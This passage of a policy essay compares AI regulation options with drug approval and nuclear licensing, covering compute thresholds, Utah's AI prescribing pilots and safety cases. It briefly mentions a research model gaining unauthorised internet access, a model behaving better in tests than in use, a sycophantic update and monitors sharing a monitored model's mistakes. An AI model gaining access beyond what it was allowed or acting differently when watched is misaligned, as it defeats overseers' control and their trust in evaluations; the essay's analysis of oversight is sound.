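Public ownership goes furthest, because it changes who makes the decision. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to train frontier models at a few highly secure sites. It would begin with a pilot, expand if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a leading training run in 2030 could need a five-gigawatt data centre and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could afford.

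A single project would end the race between its members and let them share safety research, which would address two of the market failures. But its officials would still have to choose what the system is for, and they might choose military advantage. The state would also inspect its own work, with fewer rivals to expose its mistakes. Belfield thinks institutions of this kind could take years or decades to build, so the proposal would not replace the need for rules on existing companies.

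### Model, company or use

Whichever instrument it picks, a government has to decide whether to regulate an AI model, the company that makes it, or how people use it.

A government can apply rules to an AI model before anyone is exposed to it. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, but they know in advance roughly how much computing power the training will take. Governments have therefore used computing power as a stand-in for capability. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, by Belfield's figures. A threshold this high exempts almost every company in the world, and the few it covers can easily afford the paperwork. Those companies would also find it hard to hide, since frontier training needs huge data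 centres and chips from a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies.

Thresholds based on computing power are weak because computing power is only a stand-in for a model's abilities. Guha and colleagues note that better methods can give small models abilities that once required large ones, and that clever prompting or extra software tools can make a model more capable after a regulator has classified it. Companies can also design around a threshold. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit.

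Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the leading models, whereas Guha and colleagues expect regulators to have to lower it as small models improve. They disagree partly about the threshold's purpose, and a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. It should rise if it is meant to follow the leading models, but if it is meant to guard against a fixed danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, it should fall as smaller models become able to provide that help.

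Regulating companies avoids some of the problems of regulating models. Developers change their models constantly, and a regulator of models has to decide whether each update counts as a new one. Companies are more stable, and many important precautions apply across a company's models, such as controlling who can access the trained parameters, setting out how staff report problems, and deciding who can stop a training run. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, roughly the level needed to stop criminal gangs. A rule that covered only released models would also not have applied to the research model that gained internet access at OpenAI in 2026. However, a well-run company can still release a dangerous model, and lawmakers have to guess which companies will matter.

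The case for regulating how AI is used is that harm usually depends on the use. The same model can summarise a novel or reject a job applicant, and a general test won't show how well it screens applicants. Existing agencies also know their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices, so the agency did not have to wait for Congress to pass a new one.

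Rules on use work well for hospitals, banks and employers, because regulators can find them and revoke their licences. They work badly against terrorists, who will ignore them, and apply too late to prevent harm that occurs during training. It therefore seems sensible to regulate most AI by its use, and to reserve rules on models and companies for the few developers whose systems could do catastrophic damage.

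### How regulation can itself be misaligned

A law can fail in much the same way as a badly chosen training objective. Guha and colleagues call this the "regulatory alignment problem" and distinguish between regulatory mismatch, where a rule does little about the harm that prompted it, and value conflict, where a rule may reduce the harm but only by undermining something else the public wants.

Guha and colleagues' main example is biological weapons. After students in an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got advice on pandemic viruses from chatbots, some people called for limits on language models. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia and suggested closer control of laboratories and suppliers of synthetic DNA instead. The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker now, since Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that its own models pose little biological risk.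 But the point about laboratories and suppliers still holds, because anyone who wants to build such a weapon needs materials, wherever the instructions came from.

The US government has struggled to disclose even its own use of AI. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish lists of their AI systems, but at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its face-scanning system, which it did not classify as AI. The system was added only after researchers pointed out the omission. An incomplete list can be worse than no list if people assume it is complete.

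Registration has a similar problem with enforcement. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, but almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules. The law allows penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them. The paperwork for an AI register could also drive away independent researchers, who have supplied much of what the public knows about large models.

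The Warren-Graham bill would require licences only for companies above certain levels of users and sales, so it might not have covered OpenAI before the release of ChatGPT, when the company was fairly obscure. Strict licences can also entrench the powerful developers they are meant to restrain, by protecting them from new competitors.

New York City's hiring law shows the difficulty with audits. It requires employers to have an outsider check their software for bias, but it began without clear standards, and the city delayed enforcement twice while it worked out what auditors should measure. The final rule uses an "impact ratio", which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it picks 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75. An auditor needs to know people's sex and race to calculate this, but privacy rules discourage organisations from collecting such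 data. The conflict is common. Of 25 federal agencies, 21 said data problems hindered their own checks for unequal treatment.

These examples show that the instruments are hard to use well, but they don't prove that governments should leave AI alone. Guha and colleagues recommend starting with two that need relatively little expertise inside government. One is a system for reporting adverse events, like those for drugs and aircraft, so that officials learn what is going wrong. The other is independent audits, with a public body to oversee the auditors. Incident reports are useful for harms that happen often, but they help less with the worst risks because they can't warn of a catastrophe that has never happened.

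Guha and colleagues also oppose a single new AI regulator, because at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI and a new one would have to absorb or coordinate their work. This argument is persuasive for uses such as lending and medicine, but less so for frontier training runs, which don't naturally fall under any of those eight agencies.

Last, Guha and colleagues recommend that lawmakers not assume that the meaning of words like "fair" or "dangerous" is self-evident. If Congress passes only broad principles, companies and officials will have to settle the conflicts between those principles. If Congress tries to settle them itself, it may fail to agree on anything, as Guha and colleagues say it had for a decade on privacy.

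## Should AI models be approved like drugs?

People who want the government to license AI models often have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. Under this system, called approval regulation, a company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it has run the tests the FDA requires and the agency has reviewed the results and approved it. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for "a safety review like we use with the FDA" before widespread release, according to *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposing an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability.

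Drug approval is a useful comparison because its long record includes both ways an approval system can fail, by letting in harmful products or by keeping out good ones.

### A system built after disasters

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but officials could act only once a drug was on sale. Attempts to widen their powers failed in Congress between 1930 and 1937. Then a company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent that nobody had tested, and more than 100 people died, including children. In 1938 Congress made manufacturers apply to the FDA with evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

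Under the 1938 law, which was much weaker than today's, the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse a drug, and companies didn't have to show that it worked (Peltzman, 1973, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*). In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on complaints that companies were selling minor variants of old drugs at high prices by exaggerating what they did. Peltzman doubts that these complaints would have produced a law without thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the 1938 law, although some American doctors had received it for experiments. Although the scandal was about safety, it led to a law that was largely about effectiveness. The 1962 amendments made companies prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and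 gave the agency control over testing on people.

The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes from this history that governments should act on AI before a disaster forces them to. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, draw a different lesson, noting that the FDA's powers grew alongside pharmacology, statistics and the study of clinical trials. An agency with a full veto in 1906 would have had little good evidence to base its decisions on.

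### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a promising molecule first studies it in the laboratory and in animals. If it seems reasonably safe, the company asks the FDA for permission to test it on people, and an ethics board reviews the plan. The company and the agency agree in advance on the trial's endpoints, the outcomes used to judge whether the drug worked. Trials on people usually have three phases.

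| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100, often healthy | Several months | Is it safe, and at what dose? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred with the disease | Up to two years | Does it work, and what are the side effects? |
| 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | Does it work in a larger group, and what else goes wrong? |

In the larger trials, researchers usually choose at random which patients get the new drug and which get a placebo or the standard treatment. If the two groups then fare differently, the drug is probably the reason.

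The company sends the FDA an enormous dossier containing the results and data on how it makes the drug. FDA staff review the dossier, sometimes inspect the company's records, and may consult a committee of outside experts. They then approve the drug or ask for more evidence. The approved label states the drug's uses and risks, and the company can advertise only the effects it has established. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of harm from doctors, insurers and companies, and searches health records for patterns. It can require more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

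The FDA is weaker after it approves a drug, because a company that is already selling its drug has less reason to hurry the studies it promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted another 8 for review.

### Why companies produce the evidence

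Without approval regulation, the company in the earlier example skipped the test because it could earn 10 by releasing an untested model and only 4.82 by testing it first. Approval regulation makes releasing an untested model illegal. The company can then earn 4.82 by testing or nothing by not releasing the model, so it tests. Officials don't need to estimate the possible damage in money, as they would to set a tax, but they do need to know which test to require and what counts as passing.

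Carpenter and Ezell argue that the test requirement and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would collect for itself, so the company does more testing and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Patents also make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so a drug company will soon submit another application and needs to keep a good reputation at the agency. A frontier developer that needed permission for each new model would be in the same position. AI Now contrasts this with fines, which rich technology companies can treat as a routine cost.

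The evidence is valuable beyond the approval decision. The AI Now Institute credits the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski with the point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA also publishes its own analysis of company data, which sometimes contradicts the company's. Doctors can then decline to prescribe a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, so the public doesn't depend on the FDA alone. AI has few equivalent checks, as AI Now notes, and people can use a chatbot without a professional's approval.

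### What the 1962 law cost

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. (A new chemical entity is a drug whose active chemical nobody has sold before.) Peltzman wanted to know how much of this fall the 1962 amendments had caused, so he estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without them. His model was

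new drugs in a year = a + bX + cP − kN

where X is the logarithm of recent prescription sales, P is the logarithm of recent spending on doctors, and N is the number of new drugs already introduced since 1945. Larger markets attract new drugs, and a large existing stock leaves less room for more. Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, where it explained 80% of the variation, and then projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was lower by about 25 a year, so Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline.

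Having fewer drugs could benefit patients if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman therefore estimated how much patients lost by not having the effective drugs and how much they saved by not wasting money on the ineffective ones. The losses were much larger. He put the net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all their drug purchases, and he reached the same conclusion when he used experts' ratings of the drugs instead of market data.

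Fifteen years of data is not much to fit such a model to, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 shortly before the amendments passed. Thalidomide might also have made companies more cautious without any new law. Britain had the same scandal, so it is a useful comparison. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. This is still very large, though smaller than the 66% shortfall that Peltzman's model gives for the later period. Peltzman thought this comparison understated the law's effect, because British companies also sold in America and so the law discouraged them too.

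McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a critique of the study in the same journal, and other economists later made more detailed use of the British industry as a control group. A 1977 essay in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the policy community's reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly".

The more important limitation for AI is that Peltzman measured the cost of making an existing approval requirement stricter, not the cost of introducing one, since the FDA could already refuse unsafe drugs before 1962. His article also leaves out any effect on safety, which is the main reason people want an approval requirement for AI. It is good evidence that requiring proof of effectiveness can be expensive, but weak evidence against safety approval.

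### Faster reviews, and a drug that got through

By the 1980s, patients and companies were complaining about slow reviews. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Fees now provide about half its budget. AI Now worries that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews, which gives them leverage over it.

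The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee system had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at about 56,000 years, as an extreme upper limit. But in the same year Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote the paper on AI, found with two colleagues that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Both findings can be true, since faster review can be good on average even if a rush before the deadline lets some bad drugs through.

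A harmful drug can pass FDA review. In 1999 the agency approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The next year, a trial in arthritis patients found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test that explanation. In 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken Vioxx, a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it.

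A doctor whose patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller, because heart attacks are common. Rare side effects are hard to catch because they may not occur in a trial. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial giving it to 3,000 people will have no cases. If ten million people then take the drug, it will seriously harm about 1,000 of them. Similarly, an AI model with hundreds of millions of users could do a lot of harm that even a large trial would miss.

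### How strict should the test be?

Suppose companies develop 100 products. Ninety are good and worth 5 each to society, and ten are harmful. A lax test passes 95% of the good products and 40% of the harmful ones. A strict test passes 70% of the good products and 5% of the harmful ones.

| Policy | Good products sold | Harmful products sold | Net value if each harmful product costs 50 | Net value if each costs 20 |
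|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 90 | 10 | −50 | 250 |
| Lax test | 85.5 | 4 | 227.5 | 347.5 |
| Strict test | 63 | 0.5 | 290 | 305 |

The strict test is better when a harmful product causes a loss of 50, and the lax one is better when the loss is 20. They are equally good at a loss of about 32. Either test is better than none at both 20 and 50, which fits the view that Peltzman's evidence is more about how strict an approval requirement should be than about whether to have one.

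The answer also depends on how common harmful products are. If only two in 100 were harmful, the lax test would do better, 425.5 to 338, even with a loss of 50 for each. Monitoring after sale also matters. At the original share, if officials could withdraw each harmful product after it had done half its damage, the loss would fall from 50 to 25 and the lax test would do better, 327.5 to 302.5. A regulator that can reliably undo its mistakes can be more lenient at the start. But withdrawal doesn't work for an open-weight model, because people keep their copies.

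All this assumes that the test can tell good products from harmful ones. If it can't, and passes half of each, the net benefit is −25 when each harmful product causes a loss of 50, which is worse than selling nothing. When the loss is 20, the net benefit is 125, which is worse than selling everything. An approval requirement with an uninformative test is therefore never the best policy. Finding an informative test seems to me the hardest problem for drug-style approval of frontier AI.

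### Where frontier AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell think that approval works for drugs because of conditions that took decades to develop, and that frontier AI doesn't yet meet several of them.

A drug's molecule stays the same, but developers and customers keep changing AI models. An agency would have to decide which updates count as new models, and it would have trouble pooling evidence because a report of harm from one version may not apply to another. A failed drug is also usually harmless in storage, while someone can steal an unreleased model and run it. Approval before sale would therefore come too late for some risks, so officials might need to approve large training runs as well.

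Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have good ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms from AI, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. Developers use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly try what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

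Approval rules would also be harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. Clinical trials involve hospitals, ethics boards and funding agencies, so a drug company can hardly run one in secret, whereas an AI company can test a model privately and withhold the results. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing comparable. Harm from a model can also cross borders more easily than harm from a pill, so one country's approval requirement protects it less if other countries don't have one.

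Some of these conditions favor approval more than they seem to. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in industries with few firms, and frontier AI currently has few. Its largest training runs are also hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell claim only that the conditions for approval may not exist yet.

Carpenter and Ezell would keep the FDA's practice of learning from experience. Governments could begin with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and use the results to develop standard tests. Different countries could try different rules. This might lead to a race to the bottom, but with drugs, Europe started with looser standards and moved towards the American ones. The plan's weakness, they acknowledge, is that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough.

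### Where to put the gate

The Ada Lovelace Institute is more optimistic. It interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category, which includes some medical software. It found that the models are at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially pose severe risks, and concluded that governments should regulate them in a similar way. It wants regulators to approve a model before it goes on the market, because a fault in one model can spread to thousands of products that rely on it. Dangerous uses might need a second approval. Outside auditors would check the developer's evidence, and fees from developers would help pay for the regulator.

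AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It would apply FDA-style checks mainly to particular uses of AI. Officials can test whether a program detects breast cancer, but they can't list every possible use of a general-purpose model. AI Now would still require the model's developer to document it, including its training data, so that whoever tests the final product knows what went into it.

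AI Now also wants companies to show that their systems work. AI policy has focused more on dangers than on benefits, but officials need to know both to decide whether a risk is worth taking. In the worked example, they need the 5 as well as the 50. The argument is good when applied to software that screens tenants or diagnoses patients, because its failures hurt people. It is less convincing for a general chatbot, whose makers seldom promise anything specific enough to test. Peltzman's results also suggest that requiring proof of effectiveness could be costly.

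The two institutes have different harms in mind. A hiring program has to be tested where an employer uses it, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whichever product contains it. For that kind of harm, the Ada Lovelace Institute is right that the model itself should need approval. Severe and uncertain risks make a good test more valuable, but the institute's comparison with medical devices doesn't show that such a test exists, so it doesn't show that approval would work.

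### Endpoints, updates and control groups

An AI regulator would probably have to rely on surrogate endpoints, as the FDA often does. These are early signs that stand in for the outcome people care about, such as a shrinking tumour in place of a longer life. The AI equivalent could be measuring whether a model can plan a cyberattack instead of waiting to see whether anyone uses it for one. Surrogates can mislead in the same way as training objectives. OpenAI's sycophantic update scored well on user approval, so a regulator using user approval as its endpoint would have passed it.

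The FDA already lets makers of medical software submit a plan that describes future changes and then make those changes without a new approval, though a new use still needs one. Regulators might similarly give AI developers advance permission for routine updates but require another review after a large increase in capability.

Regulators could avoid a full review of each update by approving it based on its similarity to the previous version. The FDA has a similar process for many medical devices, and the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that successive devices have gradually become less like what the agency originally approved. If each of ten updates made a model 5% riskier, no single update would look alarming, but the final version would be 63% riskier than the original.

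Control groups are possible for some questions. Researchers could randomly give some volunteers a companion chatbot and others none, and compare their loneliness after six months. To measure how much a model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task, they could give one group the model and another only a search engine. But such trials can be slow and inconclusive, as Anthropic found. A phase 3 drug trial can take four years, which would outlast several generations of models.

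A trial can't measure a model's effects on society as a whole, because there is no control group. If a model changes how a country argues about politics, it also affects people who never use it, so they can't serve as one. Regulators also can't estimate the probability of a one-time catastrophe from how often it has happened. For such risks, an agency would have to judge an argument for why the model is safe, which is closer to how regulators treat nuclear reactors than to how they treat drugs.

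### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying a form of staged approval on a much smaller problem. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with another state agency to relax a rule temporarily for one company. The state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 5 October 2026).

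The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the stages of doctors' review. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. If the doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the system never misses a case it should have refused, the company can apply to have doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the fact. In the last stage, doctors check a monthly sample of at least 10%. A severe adverse event sends the system back to full review.

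Limits on the product provide much of the protection. The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and it must turn away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. A licensed doctor's name is on each prescription, the company must carry insurance or cover its own liability, and patients can still sue. The state can end the pilot at any time.

Earlier pilots let AI renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written. In Legion Health's pilot, doctors check the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a target above 99%, and then move to monthly samples. Samples of this size can show that serious errors are not common, but they can't rule out rare ones. If doctors found none in 250 requests, the true rate could still plausibly be as high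 as 1.2%, and after 1,250 clean requests it could be 0.24%. Once reviewers see only a tenth of prescriptions, they will miss nine out of ten isolated errors unless somebody reports them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to pilots of this kind because human review becomes occasional, even though a renewal can require judging whether the patient's condition has changed.

Doctors' agreement is also a surrogate endpoint, because it shows that the AI does what doctors would do, not that patients are healthier. About three months into the first renewal pilot, run by Doctronic, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to users who tried to trick it. Doctors were still authorising every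 request, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages.

In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot (Cabrera, 2026, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program using AI*). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards and promised to involve the board more. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals. The state has also tightened Doctronic's terms. The company now needs 250 renewals for each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before it can move to the second phase.

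The pilots can loosen oversight in stages because a doctor can recognise a bad prescription and a patient who reacts badly to an acne cream can stop using it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is more reluctant to test AI systems whose mistakes could be serious or hard to reverse. The risks that worry people most about frontier models are of this kind, so the office would probably not run a pilot of a system that posed them.

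## What can AI oversight learn from nuclear power?

Regulators can't study reactor safety the way the FDA studies drugs, because accidents are too rare and too destructive to measure by running thousands of reactors and counting the meltdowns. Instead, they require a company to argue in great detail that its reactor will be safe, and then inspect the reactor for as long as it runs. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since it opened in 1975.

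Critics say that the NRC has been so cautious that it stopped the industry from growing. Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), criticises the drop in new reactors. The United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that utilities went on to complete, but of the few authorised since then, only two have entered commercial operation. If the NRC caused this, licensing AI models could hold back the AI industry too.

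### One agency with two jobs

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the weapons programme. A 1954 law also required it to encourage companies to use nuclear energy and to regulate those that did. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from a non-profit that promotes energy innovation, describes how these two jobs conflicted.

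In 1956 the AEC was considering Fermi 1, a new type of reactor cooled by liquid sodium, for a site about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's chairman told Congress he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the agency had not finished its review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, found "insufficient information" to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The AEC issued the permit anyway. A cooling problem later melted 2 of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

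During the 1960s, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload rose sixfold while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction licence went from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities wanted quicker decisions and critics wanted tougher ones, so whatever the agency decided, one side could suspect that its dual role of promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety had influenced the decision. In 1974 Congress gave promotion to a new research agency, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, and safety to the NRC.

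A presidential commission reported in 1979 that some of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's key offices still had the "promotional philosophy" of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency it had replaced as regulator. An AI regulator could have the same problem, since the US government wants its AI companies to stay ahead of China while it decides how closely to regulate them. A separate agency would help, but the president would still choose its leaders and Congress would still set its budget.

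### Permits, inspectors and shutdowns

The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) describes two ways a company can license a reactor. Under the older route, the company first gets a construction permit, which requires only a general description of the design, and then a separate operating licence before it loads any fuel. This lets it start building early, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may demand expensive changes when the plant is almost finished. The newer route, from the late 1980s, combines the permit and the licence. The company has to settle the design first, and before it can load fuel, the NRC checks that it built what it promised.

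The combined licence was supposed to make construction more predictable. The first reactors to use it, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, had a new design that needed 180 small changes during construction, and each change had to go through the NRC's amendment process. Longstreth and colleagues conclude that the combined licence was a poor fit for a new design.

This problem is worse for AI, because developers often find out what a model can do only by training it. The older route therefore seems the better template. A regulator could approve a training run based on a general plan, then test the finished model and decide whether to allow its release.

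Applying is expensive under either route. The National Academies put the NRC's fees at many tens of millions of dollars and the applicant's own tests, analyses and paperwork at many hundreds of millions. A leading AI developer could afford this, but most of its would-be competitors could not.

The NRC keeps its powers after it issues a licence. It can fine operators, and it can order changes to an existing plant if public safety requires them or if the benefits justify the cost. It stations two resident inspectors at every plant, and some AI companies have begun to imitate this by hosting outside evaluators. It can also shut reactors down without waiting for an accident. In March 1979 it closed five because engineers had used faulty calculations to check whether the reactors' pipes would survive an earthquake. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, by contrast, were voluntary.

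### Adding up the ways to fail

Early reactor rules were prescriptive. Engineers picked the accidents a plant had to survive and specified the equipment it needed. Regulators later added probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how often each will occur.

Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once every 20 years on average. It then relies on two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the expected number of total power losses per year is

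1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/50,000.

If one time in 1,000 a flood disables both generators, the reactor will lose all power about once in 14,000 years. Adding a third generator in the same basement improves this only to about once in 20,000 years, while moving one of the original two uphill brings it back to nearly once in 50,000. The method is most useful for showing which repair is worth paying for. In 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

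A probabilistic risk assessment is only as good as its list of possible failures and the numbers assigned to them. The first big American one, the Rasmussen Report of 1975, estimated that reactor accidents posed less risk than fires and plane crashes. The NRC later withdrew its approval of the report's executive summary. However, Longstreth and colleagues cite later analysis which found that the report had correctly identified the type of risk behind the Three Mile Island accident. Congress's auditors welcomed the method but warned the NRC not to rely mainly on it, because there was too little data.

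There is even less data on AI failures. An engineer can start a diesel generator a thousand times and count the failures, but a developer learns less from repeating a safety test a thousand times, for the same reasons that AI models are harder to test than drugs. Two safeguards may also share a weakness, as backup generators do when they are in the same basement. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both copies may make the same mistake.

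### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators require nuclear operators to have one. American applicants submit a safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose. *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation* (Hanson, 2025) lists the questions the NRC has traditionally asked of any design: what could go wrong, what prevents it or limits the damage, and what data and methods support those answers.

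A full case contains many claims, each with its own argument and evidence. The table gives one example claim for the reactor above and one for an AI training run.

| Part | Reactor | AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The cooling pumps will lose all power less than once in 40,000 years | The model will not get unauthorised internet access during training |
| Argument | Either generator can run the pumps, and no flood can reach both | The training computers have no live connection, and a separate system halts the run if it detects an attempt |
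| Evidence | Start-up tests, flood maps, inspection of both sites | Attacks by outside testers, logs from earlier runs, timed drills of the halt |
| An assessor's question | Could one bad delivery of fuel stop both generators? | Could the model find a route that the testers missed? |

The layout makes disagreement easier, because a critic can attack one step without judging the whole system. It also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. When the company Oklo applied to build a very small reactor, it argued that its design did not need the usual elaborate analysis. The NRC was willing to consider this, but Oklo did not adequately answer its questions, so the NRC ended its review without having to show that the reactor was dangerous.

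Belfield proposes bringing safety cases to AI in stages. Companies would first have to tell the government about planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a case that a run is acceptably safe, covering the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its plans for testing the model. Independent assessors would comment on the case, and eventually a regulator might have to approve it before training could start. Regulators already give this kind of prior approval for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield thinks the proposal would add little work, because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully.

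I think that underestimates the work. A company's internal plan doesn't have to convince a sceptical outsider, and much of the evidence that would convince one doesn't exist yet. Before training, the developer has to predict a model's abilities from those of smaller models.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod aircraft, and in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who wrote the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The regulator therefore needs staff who can find the flaws in a safety case, but AI companies can offer such people far higher salaries.

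### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but very little radiation got out. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at a plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake but recovered. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

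Before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aimed to regulate "power plants not people". After the accident, it tightened the rules on training and emergency planning, and set up an office to collect and study operating data from every plant. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

The utilities also set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities, then gives the plant a grade. It keeps its reports confidential, but at meetings of the industry's chief executives it tells them how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

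This worked because the utilities were, in the words of the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each utility had a strong interest in how the others ran theirs. Most also had no competitors in their own territories, so they lost little by sharing what they knew.

Peer pressure from the industry body, INPO, sometimes worked only when backed by the government's power to close a plant. INPO knew a great deal about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and criticised it for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its senior management was at fault, and the chairman and the president soon left.

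American reactors did get better. In the 1980s they ran just over 60% of the time, less than reactors in France, Japan or Germany. By about 2000 they ran more than 90% of the time. We can't tell how much of this was due to INPO, since the NRC had also become stricter and the utilities had commercial reasons to keep their plants running.

AI developers share some of the utilities' fear, because a disaster at one company could lead to strict laws for all of them. But they compete directly for customers and staff, so a developer may benefit from a rival's embarrassment. A developer also has more secrets to protect than a utility running a standard reactor. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need a regulator's backing even more than the original did.

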